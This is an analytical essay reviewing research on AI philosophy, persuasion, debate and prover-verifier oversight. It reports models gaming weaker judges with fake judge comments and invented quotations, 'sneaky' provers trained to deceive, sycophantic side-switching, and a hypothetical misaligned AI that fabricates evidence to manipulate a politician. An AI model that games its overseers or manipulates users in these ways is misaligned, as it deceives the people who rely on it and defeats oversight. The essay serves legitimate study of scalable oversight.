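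Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has made this case for years. In a 2026 interview with the research group Forethought, he discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

### Bad hands and bad philosophy

Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI's difficulty with philosophy to its difficulty with drawing hands. At the time, image generators made impressive landscapes but gave people six fingers or two thumbs, because hands take many poses and were small and blurry in most training pictures. Philosophy has similar problems, since a model has little good philosophy to learn from and a great deal of bad writing labeled as philosophy.

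Developers also had advantages in teaching AI to draw hands that they lack in teaching it philosophy. Anyone can see when a hand is drawn wrong, people understand how hands work, and developers can always photograph more of them. Wei Dai therefore expected the problem with hands to be temporary, and he later noted that AI had become much better at drawing them. He sees no similar reason to expect AI to improve at philosophy.

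One commenter suspected that AI-generated landscapes were just as bad as AI-generated hands, but that people didn't notice. Most viewers wouldn't notice a river that couldn't flow the way it's drawn, for example, so nobody would complain and developers wouldn't fix it. If the commenter is right, AI's mistakes in philosophy may go uncorrected for the same reason.

People also disagree about what good philosophy is. In a discussion of the same post on another forum, a commenter with a philosophy degree imagined a model trained to write like the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, which talks about the "perpetual play of signifiers" when asked how to know whether something is true. Analytic philosophers, who prize explicit argument, would call that bad philosophy. But a phenomenologist, whose tradition starts from the description of experience, might say that a plain answer about evidence and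 logic isn't philosophy at all. A developer has to choose the graders before training starts, and that choice determines much of what the model learns to treat as good.

Choosing graders from a single tradition doesn't solve this. If its members split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, at least 40% of them are wrong, no matter how capable they are, and the developer can't tell which side is wrong.

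### How much depends on the answers?

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai argues that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions. He lists five ways this could happen. People could solve the problems first and build the answers into AI. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into AI. AI could learn philosophy from humans. The world could halt technological progress after developing AI and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or AI systems could do what their users want, and enough users could care about philosophy to get the answers eventually. Because developers compete and coordinating is difficult, he finds it hard to see any of these happening without something going wrong.

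Rohin Shah was most optimistic about the last route. Wei Dai replied that an obedient AI has to ask its user about whatever it is unsure of, and that these questions can change the user's values. An AI that could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones would be one way to prevent this, but that requires understanding what makes a philosophical argument good.

Shah also gave a reason to think AI might narrow the gap between technology and philosophy. Animals can make some technical progress but no philosophical progress, so humans may be only just capable of philosophy, which would leave AI more room to improve on them at philosophy. He called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. Wei Dai thought companies might neglect philosophical ability because customers pay more for technical ability.

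So far, AI does seem to be lagging in philosophy compared with mathematics. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. In mathematics, models are already solving problems that had defeated professionals. But this is one blogger's impression, and it doesn't compare philosophy with persuasion.

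The future may also not depend on these answers. Wei Dai himself accepts a significant chance that people will get lucky and that a fairly good future won't require solving such hard problems, but he doesn't want to rely on it.

### What would philosophers' grades teach an AI?

A developer who wants a model to get better at philosophy could have it write arguments and pay professional philosophers to grade them. But this trains the model to write whatever convinces philosophers. Its arguments might also become more correct, as in the selection model, if philosophers are good enough at recognizing the truth. A developer can test how well physicists do this by giving them problems with known answers, but can't test philosophers the same way on free will, because no such set of problems exists.

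Ordinary users would probably be worse judges. When researchers had a model give advice on moral dilemmas, advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have put them off.

One possible remedy uses questions with provable answers. The developer trains the model on human approval as usual, but penalises it whenever people approve an answer that is provably wrong. The model might then learn to be less convincing when it is wrong, even on philosophical questions. There is some precedent for this, since models trained to behave badly in one narrow respect have started behaving badly in others.

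Suppose a model gains one point when a person approves a right answer and loses one point when they approve a wrong one. If it is right 70% of the time and can't tell which answers are wrong, each extra approval still gains it 0.4 points on average (0.7 − 0.3), so training keeps making it more persuasive. The penalty would have to exceed about 2.3 points to reverse this. If the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, it does best by arguing strongly when it is confident and tentatively otherwise, which is what the developer wants. But it could also learn to be careful only on subjects where someone can prove it wrong. Reinforcement learning hasn't reliably prevented other kinds of bad behaviour, so this method would probably fail too, and it isn't clear whether trying it would reduce the risk or increase it.

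Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about expert grading, because most people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers could therefore train AIs to be somewhat better at philosophy than they are, those AIs could grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion. This would work if each generation could tell good arguments from merely convincing ones at least as well as the last. If the first philosophers mistook some kinds of eloquence for skill, later generations could inherit the mistake and become much better at exploiting it. The problem Bentham's Bulldog raises is a different one, that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree.

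### Is philosophy a special problem?

A commenter on the hands post thought Wei Dai was worrying about one case of a general problem. The commenter argued that training on human judgement rewards any output that looks good, whether it is philosophy or economic policy, so researchers should work on making training reward honest and competent behaviour everywhere. The commenter also expected people to notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and refuse to give it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics.

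Wei Dai answered that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, and that they can learn from it because evidence about the economy eventually arrives, which never happens in ethics. A general solution would therefore cover philosophy only if it didn't depend on finding out the truth later. The commenter's second point applies to models that are visibly bad at philosophy. Wei Dai worries more about a model that seems to have improved, because many more people would trust it and it would be hard to persuade them not to.

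Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) takes a position between the two. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, aims for philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is objectively correct. This resembles Tarsney's test for deception. Carlsmith expects a sufficiently advanced AI to know how humans would reason about a question, and thinks the main difficulty is getting it to reason that way itself. He also thinks most philosophical mistakes are survivable, because people make them constantly and an AI that follows instructions can often ask when it is unsure.

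Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. An AI that can predict people's reactions can't always rely on asking them which kinds of influence they would accept, because it may foresee that their answer will depend on how it words the question. People also haven't worked out what counts as manipulation. Direct brainwashing clearly does, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. Decisions about settling space can perhaps wait for better AI advisers, but people need to decide what counts as manipulation before then, because those advisers may be able to manipulate the people who consult them.

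Carlsmith accepts that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other work that resists testing. Nobody can yet score a model's forecasts about the distant future, but developers can score its forecasts for next month or for events that have already happened. This gives some indirect feedback on long-range strategy, although when a decision is made only once, nobody learns what the alternatives would have led to. Ethics, he says, has no empirical feedback of this kind. Researchers can record a change in philosophers' consensus but can't tell whether the new view is right.

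*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* proposes, among other things, training on the best human examples, especially of people applying a principle to a new case, and inspecting how a model reaches its conclusions. In a reply, Wei Dai doubts that human evaluation is safe when an AI can optimise for it far better than any human could. He adds that humans disagree so much that a lot of their philosophy must be wrong. Copying it means either imposing one tradition on everyone or reproducing the whole range of disagreement.

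Inspecting a model's reasoning seems the most useful of these proposals against persuasion. If a model chose an argument because it would persuade a particular reader, its internal reasoning might show that even when the argument looked fine. But inspection wouldn't help much with a model that was sincerely mistaken.

### Should readers go by who wrote it?

When readers can't check an argument, they can judge it by its source instead. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* sets out the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's July 2026 case for journals to reject papers written by AI. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but argues that because readers have limited time and expertise, they also need evidence about the quality of the evidence. They have more reason to take a text seriously if an expert chose every word than if the expert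 merely approved a model's draft, because people easily accept words they wouldn't have chosen.

One commenter said they used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense if they worked at it, but no longer do when Claude wrote it. Others doubted that the policy would work. Dale Miller pointed out that publication in a leading journal is already strong evidence of quality, whoever the author is. Matthew Braham reported that his colleagues scored only 53% to 66% on a test of spotting AI-written text, though the samples were short, formulaic hotel reviews.

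BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) recommends that editors judge what they can assess instead of trying to establish who wrote a paper. *Publishing Robots*, by Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, goes further, proposing that journals accept excellent AI-written philosophy if at least one human sponsors each submission.

This is reasonable where referees can assess whether a paper is correct. In philosophy, they can assess whether the conclusion follows and whether the author has answered the obvious objections, but they often can't establish that the premises are true. If AI lets authors submit a hundred papers instead of one, referees will choose the most convincing from a much larger number. As in the selection model, the papers they choose will have more of whatever sways referees, which may or may not be truth.

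Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be unworthy of reading because an AI had found it, and then asked the same about a convincing answer to the hard problem of consciousness (why brain activity comes with experience at all). Alpöge has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and other people could confirm the proof by computer. Nobody could confirm the answer about consciousness that way, however convincing it was. Schwitzgebel's rule would keep such answers out of journals, but it would also exclude any that were right.

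### Can consistency stand in for a check?

Computers can check some philosophy. Arrhenius, for example, proved that every theory about the value of different possible populations has at least one implausible consequence. Results like this show that people can't keep all their principles, but don't show which one to give up.

Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of four independent principles, and an AI proves that they can't all be true. She can verify the proof, and her confidence in each principle should fall to about 71%. But the proof lowers her confidence in all four equally, so to get her to reject a particular one, the AI would still have to persuade her by other means.

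Having an AI argue both sides of a question can also limit how much credit its persuasiveness deserves, even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose an AI argues to one randomly chosen group that some moral claims are objectively true, and to another that none are. One of those answers must be false. If the AI convinces 80% of the first group and 75% of the second, it can be at most five points better at convincing people of the true answer than of the false one. Someone who starts out 50% confident in an answer should therefore be no more than about 52% confident after the AI convinces her of it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a similar two-sided design for conspiracy theories, and researchers could already use it for ethics.

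A small gap shows that the AI's success is poor evidence, but a large gap is ambiguous. It could mean that the truth is easier to argue for or that most people already preferred one answer.

### What would agreement between AIs show?

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs separately and trusting them where they converge. If they were all tracking the truth, they should tend to agree. But language models often make the same mistakes, so they may agree for that reason instead.

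Suppose five AIs answer yes-or-no questions. On some questions, a shared bias leads all five to the same answer, which is right half the time. On the rest, they answer independently, and each is right 60% of the time.

| Share of questions decided by the shared bias | How often all five agree | How often one AI is right | How often they are right when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 60% | 88% |
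| One in ten | 18% | 59% | 67% |
| Half | 54% | 55% | 53% |

In the last row, unanimous answers are slightly less reliable than a single AI's answers overall, because the AIs agree mostly on questions where the bias determines their answers. Trusting them only when they all agree would therefore make things worse. But five independent AIs that were each right about 88.5% of the time would also agree on 54% of questions, and their unanimous answers would almost never be wrong. Someone who knew only how often the AIs agree couldn't tell these two cases apart.

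Efforts to make AI safe could give models from different developers the same bias. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that training an AI to serve human values may distort its philosophy, since an AI that reasoned freely about ethics might conclude that it should pursue something else. Such training could plausibly produce an AI that firmly denies there are moral facts, because that view fits most comfortably with serving humans. If every company trained its models this way, the models might all converge on that view whether or not it was true.

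Agreement between AIs would be stronger evidence that an answer is right if the AIs had different training texts, graders and ways of reasoning. It would be strongest if they had started with opposite views, though even then one might have persuaded the others without being right.

### Does success on nearby questions carry over?

Bentham's Bulldog considers a proposal by Carl Shulman arguably the most promising. Developers would build several highly capable AIs that reason differently. For example, one might trust intuitions about particular cases more than general principles, and another might put more weight on simplicity. The developers would test them on questions with known answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performer about philosophy. An important advantage is that the selection doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so it doesn't directly reward persuasiveness.

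How well this works depends on how closely skill on checkable questions correlates with skill in philosophy. The best of 100 methods would score about 2.51 standard deviations above average on the checkable questions. Its expected lead over the average method in philosophy is 2.51 times the correlation. If the correlation is 0.5, that lead is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is excellent, but if it is 0.1, the lead is only 0.25.

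Nobody can measure that correlation directly, because philosophy has no set of marked answers. Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to expect it to be reasonably high. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, not for philosophical insight, yet the general intelligence it produced seems to have led to some philosophical knowledge, such as that the external world is real. Wei Dai is more doubtful, partly because he has seen many intelligent, careful people in cryptography who aren't especially good at philosophy. Both arguments depend on someone's judgement of what good philosophy is. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that ethics may require the right starting intuitions, which success in physics wouldn't supply. Overall, Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60%.

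Developers could reduce the uncertainty by measuring how closely methods' performance in one subject matches their performance in another, using subjects that have answers. It would be encouraging if the best methods in mathematics were also the best at predicting elections and judging historical disputes that new documents later settled. Developers could also train models only on old texts and ask them questions that philosophers once argued about and scientists later answered, such as whether matter is made of atoms. These would still be favourable cases, since evidence eventually settled them.

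Any AI chosen this way would have an excellent record on everything people can check. So people would probably trust it on ethics too, whether or not its skill carried over to ethics, much as students trusted the adviser in Jones and colleagues' study after four right answers.

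## Can a less capable judge still reach the right answer?

People increasingly have to approve AI work that they can't fully check. An official might have one afternoon to review an AI's plan for a flood wall, without knowing enough engineering to find its mistakes. If she approves a faulty plan because the explanation sounds right, the wall will be built with those faults. Her approval may also become a reward in the AI's next round of training, as raters' approval did for the models that learned to mislead them. If AI improves faster at convincing reviewers than at doing the work, more wrong answers will pass review.

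*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI work that the supervisor couldn't judge unaided. Researchers usually compare them with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer and a less capable judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as that judge.

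In these experiments, researchers usually make the adviser argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge's accuracy then depends only on the adviser's truth advantage:

accuracy = 50% + half the truth advantage

If an AI adviser argues for right and wrong answers equally often, and convinces a judge of 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, the judge is correct 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, or 60% overall. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, the same calculation gives people advised by Claude a score of about 69%, slightly less than the 70% they scored alone.

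### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two copies of an AI argue opposite sides of a question for a fixed number of rounds, and each can challenge what the other has written. A judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks an answer. The developer rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, then repeats the process with many questions.

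Suppose one debater tells the official that the flood wall is high enough, and the other replies that the calculation uses rainfall records ending in 1990. The official might never have found that mistake herself, but she can check the date once someone points it out.

Debate relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If so, the surest way to win is to be right, and training AIs to be more persuasive should make judges more accurate. The assumption could fail if a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and tangled that the opponent can't show the judge where it goes wrong, or if the opponent finds the flaw but the judge can't follow the explanation.

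### The first results

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated a question about a science-fiction story that they had read but the judge couldn't see. They argued for three rounds, writing up to 150 words each time, and software marked which quotations came from the text. Human judges got 88% of the questions right after a debate, 78% after hearing one adviser and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

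The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by having each one draft several arguments and having another model, which hadn't read the story, choose the most convincing. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when defending the right answer, and their judges were more accurate. With lone advisers, who faced no opponent, the same method made judges less accurate, because it improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

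The verified quotations probably mattered a great deal. The researchers acknowledge that without them, a debater could have made up a different story and the judge would have had no way of knowing.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including some in mathematics, logic and science where the debaters had no text hidden from the judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four AI models, three of them weaker, judged. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But on written questions with nothing hidden, only one of the four judges did significantly better with debate than when answering alone, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. On questions about a hidden article, judges did best when they could read it themselves.

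In another version, the adviser argued for whichever answer it thought was right, which is closer to how people use AI. It chose correctly on 84% of the written questions with nothing hidden. Judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong answers, so its truth advantage was close to zero. A judge who accepts 90% of such an adviser's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones will be correct 77% of the time, compared with 84% if she accepts them all. Her approval also doesn't help the developer tell which answers to reward. When an opponent could reply, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and only a few more of the right ones.

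The adviser's own mistakes fooled judges more often than the wrong answers researchers assigned to it, probably because it made mistakes on harder questions. An honest AI's errors may therefore be at least as convincing as deliberate falsehoods.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge reasoned badly, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

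### Human judges who already have a view

The story experiment avoided the opinions that people usually bring to a question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. The AI was GPT-4o, with scientific sources to cite. A lone AI adviser did the most damage when it wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer. Only 49% of them kept that answer.

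In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of one of the models that out-persuaded champion debaters. The questions covered science and technology that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

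| Human judges' accuracy, before and after help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, little-known science | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

The last row is weaker evidence than its 16-point rise suggests. The debate group started ten points behind the other group, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished nine points apart, which could easily be chance with only about 100 people in each. An accuracy of 58% is also little better than tossing a coin.

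Pooling the judges' separate answers after a debate, with more weight on confident ones, helped more. It raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

In all three experiments, human judges did better with a debate than with one adviser, though the benefit was much clearer when the debaters could quote from a text the judge hadn't seen. On contested political questions, debaters could often quote real evidence for both sides, and a judge who checked the quotations would still have to decide how to weigh them.

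### When the judge is also an AI

Developers need far more judgements than people can provide, so weaker AI models will do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut that of a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72% to 48%. They also gave groups of three identical models conflicting beliefs about a debate's topic, then had them discuss the debate. When only one model in a group had the right answer, it gave that answer up 26% of the time, while a model that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In groups of different models, these figures were reversed.

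*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly by helping it reject wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

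A developer can test both conditions in advance, but only on questions with known answers. With just five pairings, the explanation is also tentative.

### Does it matter what the debaters believe?

An AI that believes the wrong answer can defend it without lying, so the difficulty of lying doesn't protect the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* examined this with 145 moral dilemmas and disputed questions. The researchers first asked four models the questions repeatedly to find out which side each model favoured.

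The models were more successful when they argued for the side they favoured. The paper takes this as support for debate's central assumption, since arguing against one's beliefs resembles lying. However, GPT-5 gave higher quality ratings to arguments for the opposite side. It compared arguments by the same model without knowing which side that model favoured, and found those against the model's own view clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. The paper suggests that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people.

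A simpler explanation for why the better-rated arguments lost is that the judge already favoured the other side. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it picked the same side of a given question about 78% to 86% of the time, whoever was arguing. If it shared the debaters' preferences, they would have won more often on their favoured side even with worse arguments. The study did not use human judges, who could help settle this.

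The models also often abandoned their own view when told that the judge was likely to disagree. An AI that can choose which side to argue may therefore be sycophantic and choose the one its judge already prefers.

### Training with a critic

These experiments all prompted existing models to argue or chose among their drafts, but debate is meant to be a way of training models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models trained to win debates raised a judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training lone advisers to win made no difference. But two advisers who couldn't see each other's arguments helped the judge almost as much as two debaters. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers, so this was a weak test of whether lies are easy to refute.

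*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the answer key. In one version, the first model earned a reward for convincing the judge. Its accuracy rose from a little under 67% to 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. This fits the idea that once the easy gains are gone, training a model to be convincing can make it less accurate.

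The second version added a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7%, and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the first version's peak and that result. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

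The solver improved, apparently because a correct solution remained the best defence, even though the critic didn't become especially honest. The critic won almost every time by writing a great deal, until the researchers limited how much it could write. Even then, it quibbled over the wording of problems, and it invented quotations when the researchers weakened the judge.

In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic using the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict, so on these problems persuasion was harder to learn than working out the truth. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues haven't tested their method on questions without an answer key, where they expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

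### Explanations that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train an AI to make its reasoning easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with a small model called a verifier, which they trained to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for writing correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for writing incorrect solutions that it accepted. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. To keep earning rewards, the helpful prover had to write solutions that the verifier could distinguish from the sneaky prover's most convincing incorrect ones.

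People with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, though none of them had taken part in the training, but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model that is skilled at deceiving people, and people are safer only if the developer releases the helpful prover.

Checkable answers were also less often correct. On school mathematics problems, the model trained to give checkable answers got about 60% right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Which model is better to use depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose acting on a right answer gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses c. Someone who accepts every answer from the more accurate model gains 0.8 − 0.2c on average, while someone who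 spots every mistake by the more checkable model gains 0.6. The checkable model is therefore better if c is greater than 1, which is more likely when designing a flood wall than when recommending a film. Real checkers miss some mistakes, which raises the threshold.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax* also proposes a way to avoid the loss in accuracy. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution, without changing the answer, so that a weaker model can check it. In the paper's experiments, this eliminated the loss.

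Making an explanation easier to read doesn't always make it easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and that an explanation can make sense line by line while skipping a step that only a stronger model could fill in. Kirchner and colleagues' method also needs correct answers to train the verifier, so developers can't use it directly to teach an AI to explain whether a policy is just.

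### Would officials fall for a very persuasive adviser?

The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical case in which a busy politician's AI wants her to distrust a longtime human adviser. The AI has an excellent record. When she ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, she hears that the adviser has been neglecting his work, reads a critical think-tank report and gets angry emails from voters, all of which the AI has influenced or invented. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

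The AI in this story can persuade her without unusual eloquence because it has earned her trust by being useful, as Jones and colleagues' adviser did, and it controls most of what she reads. The post predicts that politicians who distrust such an AI will fall behind those who don't. It raises the hope that rival AIs might expose each other's lies, but warns that they might cooperate instead, or that a politician who saw them disagree might just pick one to believe.

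One commenter replied that officials already deal with advisers like this. Human experts often exaggerate the threats their own field studies, or let their politics bias their advice. They have influence but aren't extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events became so complicated that officials couldn't follow them even with help from rival advisers.

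The post's author answered that a human expert usually reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of their own thinking, whereas an AI could advise many officials at once and summarise their documents and conversations. The commenter agreed that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to such a capable AI, but thought the problem was how to build trustworthy advisers and that calling it persuasion was misleading.

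So they disagree more about how long officials will keep other ways of finding things out than about how gullible officials are. The comparison with human experts is reassuring while a politician can phone a rival expert or read a report that no AI has summarised. It is much less reassuring if the rival expert, the politician's staff and the voters who write to her all rely on the same AI model.

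A good record doesn't protect a judge from an AI that lies rarely. If the AI lies in one of 500 pieces of advice, its record is 99.8% accurate. If the judge has independent experts check one piece in 20, chosen at random, she has a 5% chance of catching the lie. She would do better to have them check the few decisions that matter most, since an AI that risks its reputation on a single lie will probably tell that lie about one of those.

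## What would it do to public knowledge if persuasion ran ahead?

Governments can pay experts to check an AI's most important advice, but most people who come across an argument about taxes or vaccines have to judge it by how good it seems. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* examines what would happen to their knowledge if AI became far more persuasive than any human without becoming reliably truthful. The paper predicts that AI will become that persuasive within our lifetimes and that it could plausibly still be unreliable. If AI doesn't become that persuasive, or does become reliably truthful, most of the harms the paper describes don't follow.

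### When a good argument stops being a reason

The main harm would be what philosophers call *undercutting defeat*. Suppose a father takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer reads 39°C. If a second thermometer reads 37°C, he has some evidence that she doesn't have a fever. If he finds instead that the first thermometer also reads 39°C when it is lying on the table, he has no evidence either way. She may well have a fever, but the reading is no longer a reason to think so.

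If AI can make a convincing case for any conclusion, true or false, then being convinced by a case is not evidence that its conclusion is true. The conclusion may still be true, but the person has lost her reason for believing it. This can happen even to someone who accepted a true conclusion because of a sound argument, once she learns that a case for the opposite would have convinced her just as well. AI could therefore reduce what people know without giving anyone a false belief.

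### Which arguments would lose their force?

The problem would spread beyond arguments that people know came from AI, because readers often can't tell who wrote a text. Suppose human-written arguments convince a reader of 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, while AI-written arguments convince her of 80% of both. People and AI each argue for true claims half the time, and she can't tell their arguments apart.

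| Share of arguments written by AI | Chance that a claim is true, given that an argument convinced her |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One in ten | 70% |
| Half | 58% |
| Nine in ten | 51% |

A careful human author would lose credibility because of what everyone else was publishing, though not much while AI arguments were rare.

Some arguments would stay as convincing as before, because a reader can redo a sum and a computer can check a formal proof, whoever wrote it. A book printed in 2015 would be less safe, even though no modern AI could have written it, because an AI can search millions of old pages for the most convincing human case for either side. A book that a reader finds through an assistant is therefore less safe than one she picks off a shelf.

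In *Sophistry on steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna (2025) rejects the idea that it is irrational to be persuaded by AI. He accepts that people often have to judge an argument by its source, because they can't check the data behind it. But humans also lie and make mistakes, and he sees no reason to trust AI much less than humans. He deliberately considers a favourable case, in which whoever runs the AI uses it to give real evidence for conclusions they accept.

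This disagreement is partly empirical. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, being convinced by Claude was only slightly weaker evidence of the truth than being convinced by a human, which supports McKenna's view. In the conspiracy experiments, where people were unsure and the AI was free to lie, being convinced was almost no evidence of the truth.

### Experts who stop changing their minds

People already have some reason to resist clever arguments about subjects they don't know well. Experts would lose more if persuasion ran ahead. They are now harder to fool in their own field, so an argument that convinces them is usually worth taking seriously.

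Suppose a biologist hears arguments for 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. The arguments convince her of 60% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones, or 30 true and about 48 false. If she tests the hypotheses she finds convincing, she makes a discovery about every two or three tests. Now suppose a very persuasive AI writes the arguments, and she accepts 90% of the true hypotheses and 60% of the false ones, or 45 true and 570 false. Each discovery then takes about 14 tests. She accepts more true hypotheses than before, but she would be sensible to stop acting on arguments that convince her.

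Scientists could still run experiments, but they would find it harder to decide which unlikely ideas to test. They might listen only to colleagues they already trusted, which would shut out unknown researchers and people from other fields. Mathematics would suffer much less. Ethics would probably suffer most, because if everyone had learned to ignore a good idea, no later experiment could show them it was right.

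If an AI this persuasive also knew more than any human expert, it might not matter whether human experts stayed open-minded. But AI could become that persuasive before it knows that much. AI had already beaten champion debaters in text conversations when expert reviewers were still rejecting the papers that AI agents wrote about their own open-ended research. Even if AI became better at science than people, someone would still have to decide which AI's conclusions to act on.

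*Beware epistemic collapse*, a forum post, discusses a paper that includes both super-persuasion and stubborn resistance to valid arguments among the possible effects of superintelligence. The two are compatible, since resisting arguments is a sensible response to a world full of persuasive false ones. The paper also lists the danger that society will ignore a discovery as big as heliocentrism. It still expects superintelligence to improve society's decisions overall, but the post argues that this is far from clear.

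People may not resist every argument equally. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* also warns of more *motivated reasoning*, in which people reason toward a conclusion they already want. A woman who wants to believe that a risky investment is safe currently has to find a respectable argument for it, and may fail. An AI could write her one on request. She could then dismiss her sister's objections on the grounds that anyone can get a convincing argument for anything, while still trusting the argument the AI wrote for her.

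### Who supplies the arguments?

McKenna's own worry is that a few companies could come to determine which arguments people hear. Nobody can think of every argument about an issue alone, so people rely on what friends, newspapers, think tanks and universities put forward. McKenna calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments". Ideally, it gives people a representative sample of the arguments on each side. But AI can produce huge numbers of arguments for any conclusion within minutes, and only a few companies can afford to build the leading models. The worry applies even if AI doesn't lie and is no more persuasive than people.

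Suppose there are ten good arguments for a new tax and ten equally good ones against it, and a voter has time to hear only ten. If eight of those favour the tax, she may become confident that it is a good idea, even though every argument she heard was sound. The company that supplied the arguments might believe it was helping her.

This problem and undercutting defeat need different solutions. An AI that gave only sound arguments for true conclusions would make being convinced good evidence again, but its owner could still decide which truths people heard. Dividing control among thousands of developers would reduce the owners' power, but wouldn't help readers much if all the models were as good at arguing for false conclusions as for true ones.

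McKenna relied on studies that found AI about as persuasive as humans, and thought it far from obvious that AI would ever be significantly more persuasive. The contests with debaters and canvassers have made that part of his paper outdated, but they support his emphasis on quantity, because the AI's advantage came mostly from supplying more information faster. *Believe Me*, a newsletter article about the contests, reports that the researchers also worry about such systems giving power to whoever controls them.

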